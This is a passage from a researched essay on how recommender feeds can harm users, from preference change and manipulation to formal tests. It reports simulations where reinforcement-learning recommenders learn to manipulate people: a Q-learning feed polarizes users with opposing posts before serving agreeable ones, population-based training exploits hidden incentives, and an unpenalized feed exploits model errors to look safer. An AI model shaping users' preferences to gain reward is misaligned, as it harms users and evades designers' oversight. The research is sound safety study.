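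Their mathematical model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Each item has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 chooses whether to leave. System 2 gets value from the items until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. The model subtracts the value of the time spent on each item, which the user could have spent elsewhere.

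Suppose each item is worth 2 units while system 2 still wants more and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes always subtracts 1 unit. If q is 0.9, system 2 wants ten items on average, for a net gain of 10 units. System 1 then keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each a net loss of 1 unit.

| Feed | p | q | Average items watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
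| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| More compulsive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 0.95 | 21 | 19 |

Both changes nearly double the time people spend. A team that measured session length would count either as a success, although the compulsive feed removes almost all of the user's gain and the worthwhile one more than doubles it. If the team raised p further, to 0.95, a visit would leave the user 9 units worse off on average. The user, deciding with System 2, would foresee this and stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

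The platform in the model tries to make users happy, and its only mistake is to treat what they do as what they want. Changing a company's incentives would therefore not be enough to fix the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms supplement behavioural data with other information about which content resembles crisps and which resembles salad.

The model is theoretical, so experiments would have to show how many people have such self-control problems and how severe they are. Kleinberg and colleagues also make an openly stated moral assumption that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. That seems right for someone who keeps scrolling at 2 a.m. and hates it. But the model treats system 2's preferences as fixed, while the girl's considered preferences had changed by December, when her system 2 also favored the dieting videos.

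### When the feed changes the standard

One argument for judging the feed by what the girl wanted in January is that the dieting videos had not yet influenced her preferences then. If the feed were judged by later preferences, a company could pass the test by waiting until its users had come to like what it gave them.

But earlier preferences are not always wiser. A student may start the year bored by jazz and love it by December because his feed kept suggesting it. His December feed would seem bad if it were judged by his January tastes. A man who grew up despising his neighbours' religion may lose that contempt after watching their videos. Always giving priority to earlier preferences would protect prejudice and ignorance as well as health. Later preferences also matter because the person who holds them has to live with the result.

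Philosophers who study poverty and oppression have faced a version of this problem. They call a preference adaptive if a person has adjusted it to fit what is available, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone who has never been allowed to go to school may sincerely say she doesn't want an education. Her contentment is weak evidence that she has lost nothing, because the deprivation helped produce it. In the same way, the girl's approval in December can't show that the feed did her no harm.

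Her later preferences aren't necessarily worthless. A runner who injures her knee and learns to love swimming has also adapted, and she is better off than if she kept longing for marathons. So knowing how a preference formed isn't enough to tell whether acting on it is bad for the person. The comparison with feeds is also loose, since adaptive preferences usually form when people have too few options and an app offers millions of videos, although in practice the girl chooses among the few that the software shows her.

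The dieting videos may not require a choice between the two sets of preferences, because health is a welfare interest in Feinberg's sense and an eating disorder sets it back in both January and December. Changes that don't affect health or safety, such as a user's move from cookery videos to street fights, are harder to judge. Feinberg's welfare interests and Harman's list offer little guidance on them.

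Another approach is to ask what people want to want. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a feed should respect these preferences about preferences. A person can enjoy a film and wish she didn't (a guilty pleasure), or dislike exercise and wish she liked it. People also care about how their tastes change. One of the two writers dislikes mushrooms but would be glad to acquire a taste for them, so a feed that gave him that taste would help him, though he might still object if it used trickery.

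Ashton and Franklin criticise formal penalties on preference shifts, which apply when a user's preferences differ from what they would have been under some other feed. This comparison can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They suggest asking people which changes they welcome, and compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. A feed could also show users what it has inferred about their tastes and let them correct it.

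The proposal works well for guilty pleasures, where the user already has a complaint and the company only has to ask about it. It works less well for the girl. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might also change a person's meta-preferences, and so get her permission for everything else. They say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences but that a chronic illness can change them. An eating disorder could plausibly do the same. The girl may be proud of wanting to be thin. One could ask what she thinks of that pride, and then what she thinks of her answer, with no obvious place to stop. Asking for consent also requires a company to predict how a video will change someone, and it usually doesn't know enough to do that.

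A reasonable rule might judge changes of taste by the user's meta-preferences, and changes that affect health or safety by the user's welfare interests. People would still disagree about cases in between, such as a feed that gradually makes a devout teenager lose interest in religion. Her parents, her earlier self and her later self may all disagree about whether this harmed her, and no one has shown that any of them must be right.

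### False beliefs

Changed beliefs are easier to judge than changed preferences in one respect, because beliefs can be true or false. If a feed convinces someone that a safe medicine is dangerous, her new belief is false regardless of what she thought before the change or thinks after it.

Whether the false belief is itself a harm is a separate question. Someone who wrongly thinks that a battle took place in 1643 will probably never suffer for it, but someone who wrongly fears a medicine may refuse it and become seriously ill. These cases suggest that false beliefs harm people only through their consequences. The opposing view, that a false belief can be a harm in itself, relies on cases without such consequences. A man who believes that his colleagues respect him, when they mock him in private, may live contentedly until he dies, yet many people would still say that his life went worse than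 he thought. If people have an interest in understanding their own situation, deception sets back that interest even when they never find out.

Safety engineers can accommodate both views. If the stakeholders list only illness as a loss, a false belief about medicine is a step towards that loss, and the hazard is a feed with too many false medical claims. Some people will hold such a belief without becoming ill, since a hazard does not always lead to a loss. If stakeholders also value an informed public, they can list widespread ignorance as a loss. Listing every individual error would be impractical, because anyone who uses a feed, a library or a school will acquire some false beliefs.

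Truth is not always a convenient standard. Kovacs and colleagues note that people often dispute what counts as misinformation, and a feed can also mislead without containing anything false. If it shows a user every burglary in a large city, the user may greatly overestimate the risk even if each report is accurate, and checking the reports one at a time would not reveal the problem.

### When influence becomes manipulation

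Some writers care more about how a person's preferences changed than about the preferences she ends up with. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review existing definitions of manipulation and identify four elements that these definitions combine in different ways.

- **Incentives.** The software has an incentive to influence a person if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. To check this, one can draw a diagram with arrows from each recommendation to the user's later state and from there to later rewards. Software that maximises the total reward over many steps has an incentive to change the user if that makes future clicks easier to get. It need not act on the incentive, since it may lack the data or the capacity to find out how.
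- **Intent.** Here Carroll and colleagues mean that one can understand the software as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They are not claiming that it has a mind, and they hold designers responsible either way. One definition they discuss, modelled on criminal law, requires that the software had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it and benefited from it.
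- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the software is trying to change them. People who don't notice an influence can't consent to it or resist it.
- **Harm.** This brings back the baseline problem. If the baseline is the person's initial state, any change counts as harm, including what a reader learns from the news.

Each element is hard to establish for a feed. A company can usually say what its software maximises, but any model of the user inside the software may be impossible to interpret. Covertness is hard to judge because even the designers may not understand what the system does, and asking users whether a feed changed them may prompt them to say yes.

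A test based on covertness also misses some manipulation. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of a guilt trip, which can be manipulative even when the victim knows exactly what is happening. Ashton and Franklin agree that a person can know how a manipulation works and still fall for it. An app could likewise manipulate a user without hiding anything, by displaying a countdown to the loss of their 200-day streak.

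Harm and manipulation are different. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation forms, where making donation the default greatly raises registrations because people rarely change a default. Some would call that a beneficial manipulation, although it can also seem to bypass people's judgement. Harm can also occur without intent. A feed that predicts only the next click might fill up with dieting videos because a girl kept searching for them, and she could become ill. The system would have planned nothing about her future state, so there would be no intent by the criminal-law definition.

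For that reason, manipulation would be a poor definition of an accident, but it is more useful for deciding which changed preferences to respect. The student who came to love jazz could see what the feed was suggesting and ignore it, which is a reason to accept his new taste. A viewer whom autoplay has drawn into a 40-part series may continue only because he has already watched 25 episodes, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that software could learn to exploit this tendency. His viewing would then be weak evidence of what he values. Carroll and colleagues conclude that manipulation has no agreed definition and no reliable measure, so no one can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it.

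### Harm to groups and to society

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes three levels of harm in *Beyond the Individual* (2021). Individual harm sets back the interests of a person. Collective harm sets back the interests of a group, such as a minority. Societal harm sets back an interest that society as a whole holds, beyond the sum of its members' interests. If a feed spreads incitement against a minority, a man attacked by a mob suffers individual harm, the minority that now avoids the town centre suffers collective harm, and the wider public may suffer societal harm by losing a political life free from violence.

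Renee Shelby and colleagues instead sort harms into five types, based on their impact. Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025) summarise these types in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*. Representational harms include stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a social group. Allocative harms are unfair distributions of resources or opportunities, as when Facebook delivered job and housing adverts unevenly by race and gender. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people or demands more effort from them. Interpersonal harms affect people's relationships and well-being, and societal harms affect wider institutions and culture.

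Quality-of-service harm can be hard to distinguish from dissatisfaction. One dull film suggestion is a nuisance, but if the software reliably gives worse suggestions to everyone who speaks a particular language, the group may have a complaint that no single viewer has. The comparison is then between groups rather than between feeds. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) separate factors that justify different treatment from morally arbitrary ones, such as race. They require that people who are alike in the justifying factors face the same distribution of benefits and harms, whatever their race. This condition detects only unequal harm, so a feed that made every group equally ill would satisfy it.

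Herlihy and colleagues at Pinterest extend these lists to recommenders that contain generative models, which produce text or images. Such a model might write labels for a picture or rephrase a user's search, and it can infer personal attributes that the user never mentioned. A search for "books for teenagers" reveals an age range but no gender, and harm may arise if the software infers a gender and relies on it too heavily. In another study they cite, names associated with Black Americans led conversational recommenders to suggest cheaper restaurants.

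They also describe harms that come from combining the parts, when users' inputs fit badly with the designer's goals or with the generative model's built-in tendencies. They call one of these "sanitization", and warn that efforts to prevent harm can cause it. Their work is conceptual, so it helps analysts decide what to look for but doesn't show how often these harms happen.

### Small effects on many people

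Some collective harms are sums of individual ones, and the sum can be large even when each individual harm is small. Suppose scores for depressive symptoms follow a bell curve in a population of 100 million, and 2% of people score above the threshold for a clinical diagnosis. That threshold is about 2.05 standard deviations above the average. If a feed raises everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.95 above the new average. About 2.5% of people then score above it, so roughly half a million more people qualify for a diagnosis.

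For comparison, 0.1 standard deviations on an IQ test is 1.5 points. Hardly anyone would notice such a change in themselves, and researchers usually call an effect of that size small. Most of the new cases were already close to the threshold, so the extra suffering is less than if half a million people had suddenly fallen ill. The new cases would also be hard to identify, because about four in five of the 2.5 million people above the threshold would have been there anyway, and their scores don't show which ones.

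The calculation assumes that the feed affects everyone equally. Suppose instead that it moves 5% of people by two standard deviations and does not affect the rest. The average shift is still 0.1 standard deviations, but about 4.3% of the population lies above the threshold, an increase of 2.3 million people instead of half a million. If the affected 5% were unusually cheerful to begin with, there might be almost no new cases. Researchers therefore learn little about the number of people harmed from an average effect unless they also know how the effect varies from person to person.

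Lost trust in elections damages an arrangement that everyone shares, in which losers accept defeat and governments change peacefully. A voter who stops believing the official results may feel no worse, and people who have never opened the app lose as much as its heaviest users. The arrangement may survive a good deal of private doubt and then fail quickly once enough people expect others to reject the result. The effect of one more doubter depends on how many there already are, so multiplying an average loss by the number of users would give a meaningless figure.

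Effects on a whole country are also harder to measure. Researchers can compare users who have a feed with users who don't, but they can't easily compare a country that has the feed with the same country without it. Lower trust in an institution isn't always a harm. Where officials rig elections, a feed that leads people to distrust the results has corrected a false belief. A hazard analysis that lists trust as something to protect should therefore specify trust that the institution deserves.

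### The charge of paternalism

A critic might accept all of this and still object to calling a feed harmful when its user likes it. John Stuart Mill argued that power may be exercised over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, contrasts this with perfectionism, the view that the state may steer citizens towards flourishing lives, for example by taxing gambling. A regulator who limits dieting videos for adults who are happy with their feeds looks like a perfectionist, or at least like someone who thinks he knows what is good for them better than they do.

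The objection is weak for children, whom Mill exempted. It doesn't apply to incitement or damaged elections either, because these harm other people. It is also weaker for recommendations because Mill was concerned with compulsion, and a company that stops recommending a video hasn't forbidden anyone to watch it or prevented adults from searching for it.

Another reply draws on Kleinberg and colleagues' example of a party guest. If the guest wants the host to take the crisps away, doing so respects his wishes. Similarly, much of what looks like paternalism towards users of feeds may only be acting on their system 2 preferences. Optional limits and content warnings do much to serve those preferences, which is why Kovacs and colleagues favour them over bans.

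Another reply is that somebody already decides what is good for users. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, observe that designers set the goals of a recommender and choose how to evaluate it, while users mostly take part as research subjects. No feed can simply reflect what people want, because someone has to choose the weights. They would have users, creators and other affected people design the system as equals, using methods that began in the Scandinavian labour movement. This makes the judgement about harm less of an imposition, but the problem of changed preferences remains, because users who have spent five years with a feed may rely on tastes they acquired from it when they help design the system.

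These replies don't resolve the case of an adult with an eating disorder who welcomes dieting videos and still endorses them after careful thought. Limiting what her feed recommends overrides her judgement for her own good, even if she can search for the videos herself. People who want the limit should argue that her health matters enough to justify this, instead of claiming that she secretly agrees with them.

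## Mathematical tests for unsafe influence on users

Computer scientists have proposed several ways to calculate whether a feed influences its users unsafely. Most address the concern that a feed may make its users more predictable. If a woman reads about politics, gardening and football equally, and a man reads only about one football club, software can guess the man's next click far more often than the woman's. If a company trains its software to maximize clicks over a whole year, the software may get more clicks by narrowing the woman's tastes than by learning to serve them.

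In Ashton and Franklin's summary, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a recommender can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable. The worry applies most directly to recommenders that use reinforcement learning, because they can choose a recommendation for its effect on later rewards. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants to narrow users' interests.

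Also in 2019, Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, urged effective altruists, who look for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, to work on recommenders. They estimated viewing time on these systems at 100 million years per year. If better recommendations would improve that time by even 1%, going without them loses the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually. They also listed side effects such as damaged relationships and political radicalization. A commenter objected that two of the four sources for these were news articles, and that a third, on phones and cognitive capacity, gave no reason to blame recommenders rather than email. In October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note calling the evidence for concrete harms "quite weak and speculative", though they said their main argument didn't strongly depend on it.

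Formal models can show which designs would produce the harm and what a company would have to measure to detect it, but they can't supply the missing evidence.

### Incentives that training can uncover

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when software acts on an incentive to change its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. The change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm helps drivers avoid the crashes it predicted. Krueger and colleagues consider it a kind of cheating when designers wanted better predictions about users and the software changed the users instead.

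An incentive is called hidden if the software would not learn to act on it, however long it trained. In software trained only to get the next click, the incentive to influence later clicks is meant to stay hidden. The software may well change what a user wants, but its training shouldn't reward it for showing a post on Monday that brings clicks on Friday.

To see whether such incentives stay hidden, Krueger and colleagues built very small tests. In one, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The program is set to count only the current round, so it should never cooperate. Cooperating stands for giving up a click today to shape the user for tomorrow, so a program that cooperates fails the test.

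Programs passed the test under ordinary training but often failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, in which many copies learn side by side and an outer program regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so they spread. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, failed in three of five runs even without this addition. The goal never changed, so an engineer who reviewed only the goal would not have noticed a problem.

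They then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar articles, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and by more. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those with population-based training changed their users more than equally accurate ones without it.

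Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the effect of articles on users into the simulation. The experiment therefore shows that the training method affects how far software exploits such an effect if it exists, but it can't show that news changes people. Their proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the copies among separate groups of users so that no copy benefits from its own earlier influence. It worked well in the small tests but poorly in the news simulation, which is a reason to be cautious about any safeguard that has passed only simple tests.

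### A recommender that polarizes its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines whether a learning algorithm would learn to manipulate users on its own. In the paper's first example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The software has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A realistic model therefore has to include opinions that the software can't observe. It also has to allow for recommendations to change those opinions.

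Once the model includes these opinions, a recommendation can earn clicks by a second route. It can appeal to the user as she is, or it can change her opinions so that later recommendations succeed. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of the second route user tampering, and they define it in two steps:

- Tampering is **learnable** if the software can affect a user's hidden opinions and would gain reward by doing so.
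- The software **exploits** tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations never changed anyone's preferences.

In symbols, the second condition is that π(s) ≠ π′(s) for some situation s, where π is the strategy the software learned and π′ is the strategy the same training would have produced in the imaginary world.

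Their simulation offers each user 30 political posts in a row. For each post, the software chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Posts from the opposing side make users more partisan, which raises their chance of clicking on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

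An example with invented numbers shows how tampering can increase clicks. If the software shows the strong-left user 30 left-wing posts and her opinions don't change, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12. Suppose instead that showing her eight right-wing posts first would push her to the 75% limit. Those eight posts would yield an expected 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 clicks, and the 22 left-wing posts that follow would yield 22 × 0.75 = 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

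The Q-learning algorithm consistently found a strategy of this kind. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified the user's political side. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the other side (left-wing posts for a right-wing user, for example), even though the user was unlikely to click on them. In the second half, it mostly showed posts the user agreed with. It couldn't polarize centrists, so it showed them posts they liked. The same pattern appeared with users it had not encountered in training.

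A much cruder strategy, which recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this troubling because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a safer one did nearly as well. The similar rewards also mean that a company might give up little by choosing the safer strategy.

The result depends on the polarization rule, which the paper describes as greatly simplified. The simulation also uses a basic version of Q-learning, which provably approaches the best strategy, rather than the neural-network version more common in industry. The paper acknowledges that the simulation is less useful for understanding how tampering would appear on a real platform.

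The definition also doesn't separate good influence from bad. A music app might learn to play a newcomer some easy jazz first because she will then enjoy harder pieces later. It would have no reason to do this if songs never changed anyone's taste, so the definition counts it as exploiting tampering. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis that followed up this work, Sparr (2022) deliberately rewarded simulated recommenders for manipulating users, one to polarize them and another to depolarize them. Both would aim to change opinions, so the definition covers the depolarizing one too.

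An obvious fix is to model a user's preferences separately and reward the software for the engagement this model predicts, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user would then not increase the software's reward. But if a friend got the user interested in politics, the software would still treat her as uninterested. To update the model correctly, engineers would have to know which changes the feed caused, and Kasirzadeh and Evans regard that question as unresolved.

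### Estimating a shift before it happens

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to answer this question in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their method is the most complete of the formal proposals because it predicts how a feed will change preferences, measures whether the change looks suspicious, and trains the recommender to avoid such changes. Carroll also led the later review of manipulation described in the previous section.

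The method starts with a model of the user. A list of numbers represents the user's current preferences, and another list represents each item. To find an item's value to the user, one multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The user tends to choose valuable items but not always, and the chance of choosing an item is proportional to

(how common the item is in the feed) × e^(β × value)

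where β measures how consistently the user follows her preferences. Take two equally common items worth 0.8 and 0.2. If β is 1, she picks the better one 1.8 times as often as the other, and if β is 4, she picks it 11 times as often. A user with a high β is easier to predict and easier to please.

The next step is to estimate preferences from the company's logs, which record what each user saw and chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from her history. The choice formula converts this estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices in the logs. This training doesn't require data on users' actual preferences.

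Engineers can then estimate how a user's preferences would develop under a new feed before any real person has seen it. In each of many runs, they simulate the items the feed would show, let the model choose one, add that choice to the history and repeat.

Carroll and colleagues judge the result by comparing it with preference changes they are willing to trust. One option is no change at all, which they call very crude because people's tastes also change for ordinary reasons. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw items at random, which they call a natural preference shift. They would like to know how preferences would evolve in someone who could see everything available and choose freely. The random feed is a practical substitute that at least removes the recommender's own choices.

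Finally, they measure the distance between the two sets of preferences. For each item that the user chooses under the tested feed, they take its value under her present preferences and subtract the value it would have had under the trusted ones:

D = Σ E[x·u(tested) − x·u(trusted)]

Here x is the chosen item, each u is a set of preferences, E is an average over possible choices, and Σ adds up the steps. A large D means she likes what she chooses now but would have liked it less otherwise.

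### A worked example

Suppose that a user's preferences for dieting videos and cookery videos start at (0.5, 0.5). Under a random feed they would drift to (0.55, 0.45), and under the tested feed they reach (0.8, 0.2). The simplest way to compare the outcomes is to add up the absolute differences:

|0.8 − 0.55| + |0.2 − 0.45| = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5

Measured from where she started, the distance would be 0.6, so the random baseline excuses 0.1 of the shift as natural.

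Carroll and colleagues' formula gives a different number because it depends on what she chooses. A dieting video is now worth 0.8 to her and would have been worth 0.55, a gap of 0.25. For a cookery video, the gap is 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25. If four in five of her choices are dieting videos, the average gap is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15 per choice. If she chose both kinds equally often, the gaps would cancel and D would be zero, even though her preferences had changed just as much. A feed could therefore change someone's preferences considerably and still score well if she didn't act much on her new tastes.

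### What the penalty achieved in simulation

During training, Carroll and colleagues reward the feed for the value of the user's choices under each of three sets of preferences: her current ones, her initial ones and those a random feed would have given her. Apart from a change of scale, this is the same as rewarding engagement and subtracting a penalty for each of the two distances.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, with 10,000 records of ten choices each. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. They were also designed to be more consistent in some regions of taste than in others, which created an incentive for the software to move them toward those regions. The table shows the total value of users' choices over a session, for feeds optimized for immediate or long-run reward.

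| Feed | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run feed without a penalty produced the most engagement, but users ended up choosing items that had about zero value by their initial standards. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which few companies would consider small. Engagement was about 8% lower than with the unpenalized immediate feed.

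These figures come from feeds trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to train its feed on the estimated model. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalty still worked, and the three values totaled 15.52 with it and 3.36 without it. But under the estimated model, the feed without a penalty scored 7.17, more than twice its true total, perhaps because it had learned to exploit the model's errors. The two feeds were still ranked correctly, so a company could have used the estimates to choose the better one. But because the estimates made the worse feed look much safer than it was, a company with a fixed safety limit might have approved a feed that violated it.

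Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which long-run training would manipulate preferences, and they note that not every real setting has that property. Their method needs a formula for how preferences lead to choices, though moderate errors in that formula made the results only slightly worse. The method also treats whatever drives the next choice as a preference and leaves out long-term aims, so it would count someone who scrolls until 2 a.m. and hates it as preferring to scroll.

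### Welcome changes and bad baselines

The formula also flags changes that users wanted, because it has no term for what they wanted to become. Suppose the user in the worked example had always wanted to enjoy opera, and came to enjoy it after a few months of well-chosen recordings instead of dieting videos. Her preferences would again be (0.8, 0.2) instead of (0.55, 0.45), and the distance would again be 0.5, so the formula would flag her too. Ashton and Franklin make this objection on the basis of meta-preferences.

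Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless feeds, and say that a flagged shift should lead to further investigation. That is reasonable when a person reviews the flags. It works less well in training, where the software subtracts the penalty automatically and learns to avoid harmless influence too, such as introducing users to opera.

The baseline can also make a harmful feed look safe. A random feed draws on all the videos on the platform, so if a large share of them promote dieting, random viewing could push a user towards (0.75, 0.25). The distance to the tested feed would then be only 0.1. The shifts that Carroll and colleagues call natural depend on what creators have uploaded, often in response to an earlier ranking formula.

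People don't usually want a random feed either. In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's post, someone who works on Netflix's recommender guaranteed that people would rather have Netflix's and YouTube's recommendations than random ones. Another commenter was less sure, having tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to watching more than intended. A baseline that nobody would choose can still be useful for comparison, but calling it safe requires some other justification.

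### Comparing feeds without looking at users

A regulator can't see a user's preferences and usually can't see the ranking code. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed an audit that requires neither. The auditor runs the company's software on two inputs, such as two invented users who differ only in sexual orientation, and compares the resulting feeds. The test considers the decisions a reader would make after seeing each feed, such as where to eat, whether to get vaccinated or how to vote. The software passes if nobody could use those decisions to confidently tell the two inputs apart. They call this property decision robustness.

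Their audit estimates the statistical pattern behind each feed, without observing any decisions, and fails the software if the two patterns differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose the auditor measures only the political slant of posts, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1 within each feed, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly failing the software. With 100 posts per feed, the software fails if the average slants differ by about 0.28 or more. With 1,000 posts per feed, a difference of 0.09 is enough. The audit's strength is that feeds that can't be told apart can't lead readers to systematically different decisions. But a detectable difference may still be too small to matter to anyone.

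Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, applied the same idea to a single user. The auditor compares her ranked feed with a baseline feed, such as posts from the accounts she follows in chronological order. They chose this rule partly because American law makes it hard to hold platforms responsible for the content they carry or to ban categories of speech, and the rule doesn't require anyone to define harmful content. They also find conditions under which the platform could comply without losing much money. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) considers both kinds of comparison and looks at feeds over a period of time, which Cen and Shah's original model did not.

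The baseline again determines what the audit can find. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that if a user follows conspiracy theorists, her baseline feed will contain conspiracy theories, and her ranked feed may contain them too. Similarly, a girl who already follows 40 dieting accounts could have a dangerous feed that passes the audit. The audit would flag a feed that introduced dieting videos to a girl who followed only her friends, but it would also flag one that introduced a lonely teenager to a helpful support group. Cen and colleagues recommend using the audit alongside other rules.

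### Removing the incentive

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives in 2022. According to Ashton and Franklin, the method identifies the causal path through which recommendations change preferences and prevents the software from using anything on that path to achieve its objective. In the polarization example, a right-wing post makes a left-wing reader more partisan, which brings in extra clicks later. A path-specific objective would give the software no credit for those extra clicks, though it would still reward a click on the post itself. Showing the post would then score poorly, because the reader rarely clicks on such posts.

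To separate the two kinds of click, engineers need a causal model of what the reader would have clicked on if earlier posts had not changed her, but they don't need to decide which preferences are good. This proposal also discourages some influence that users would welcome. For example, it would remove the incentive for the music app described earlier to start with easy jazz.

Software can also change people without any incentive to do so. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive to change preferences from creating one to preserve them. They often prefer the former, since a feed designed to prevent all change would also prevent changes that come from good arguments. But Carroll and colleagues note that even feeds that can't plan can influence users in undesirable ways. In their simulation, the feed optimized for immediate results moved users in the same direction as the one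 optimized for the long run, but less far. Removing the incentive therefore makes deliberate-looking strategies less likely but doesn't limit how far a user's tastes can move.

### Trading clicks against harmful choices

Chee and colleagues define harm by what people choose to consume, not by how much they change. In their model, someone has labelled certain items harmful and the platform never recommends them. A user can pick a recommended item or go and find something elsewhere, and what she finds may be harmful. The recommender maximises

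(probability of a click) − λ × (probability of a harmful choice)

where λ sets how heavily harm counts.

If tastes never change, λ makes no difference to the recommendations. Suppose 10% of the items a user would choose elsewhere are harmful. If she has an 80% chance of clicking on a recommendation, her chance of making a harmful choice is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, and this falls to 1% if the chance of a click is 90%. The recommendations that attract the most clicks also prevent the most harm, because they keep her from choosing something elsewhere. Chee and colleagues prove that when tastes are fixed, the usual method of recommending the items with the highest predicted appeal is optimal for every value of λ, so a company could add a harm penalty to its formula without changing the feed.

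The conclusion fails once recommendations affect tastes. In the model, each choice moves the user's preferences slightly towards the chosen item, while her original preferences pull her back. Suppose the feed with a 90% click rate gets its clicks from violent but permitted films, and these raise the harmful share of her other choices from 10% to 30%. The chance of a harmful choice is then 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, which is worse than the 2% from the less popular feed. Chee and colleagues also prove that a natural shortcut, in which engineers alternate between updating the recommendations and updating the preferences, can do arbitrarily worse than the best solution, so the two have to be worked out together.

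Chee and colleagues tested their method on real film ratings from the MovieLens database, with simulated changes in taste. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. For action films, their method had an 81.0% chance of a click and a 5.5% chance of a harmful choice. The figures were 77.8% and 7.1% for a recommender that ignored changes in taste, and 48.7% and 16.2% for random recommendations. They say their method beat every alternative on both measures in all five genres, but for fantasy films the shortcut got slightly more clicks with the same rate of harm.

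Their method did well by recommending films that users would come to like and that were unlike the harmful ones, which is a useful hint for designers. But a "severe" rating, like the content warnings that Kovacs and colleagues used, isn't direct evidence of harm. The assumption that the platform never recommends harmful items also excludes the case that worries most people, in which the dieting videos are in the feed itself. λ weights harm against clicks but doesn't set a limit on harm. At the value of 100 used in the tests, one extra harmful choice per 1,000 would be acceptable in exchange for more than 100 extra clicks.

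### What each proposal needs

In 2024, Carroll and co-authors analysed the general problem, in which a person's standard for judging outcomes changes over time and an AI system can influence it. They compared eight definitions of good behaviour for such a system, including ones that judge everything by the person's initial standard or by the standard she holds at each moment. Each definition either permitted influence that the person might not want or was too cautious, so they suggest a straightforward solution may not exist.

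The proposals differ mainly in what they ask someone to decide or measure in advance.

| Proposal | What it treats as unsafe | Baseline | What someone must observe or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Better performance through changing the users | The same software with simpler training | Users' interests and the make-up of the audience |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | A strategy that relies on changing opinions | The strategy learned where posts change nobody | How posts affect hidden opinions |
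| Carroll and colleagues (2022) | Preferences far from trusted ones | Initial preferences or a random feed | What users saw and chose, and how preferences lead to choices |
| Cen and colleagues | A feed that could lead to different decisions | For example, a chronological feed | Both feeds, but no users |
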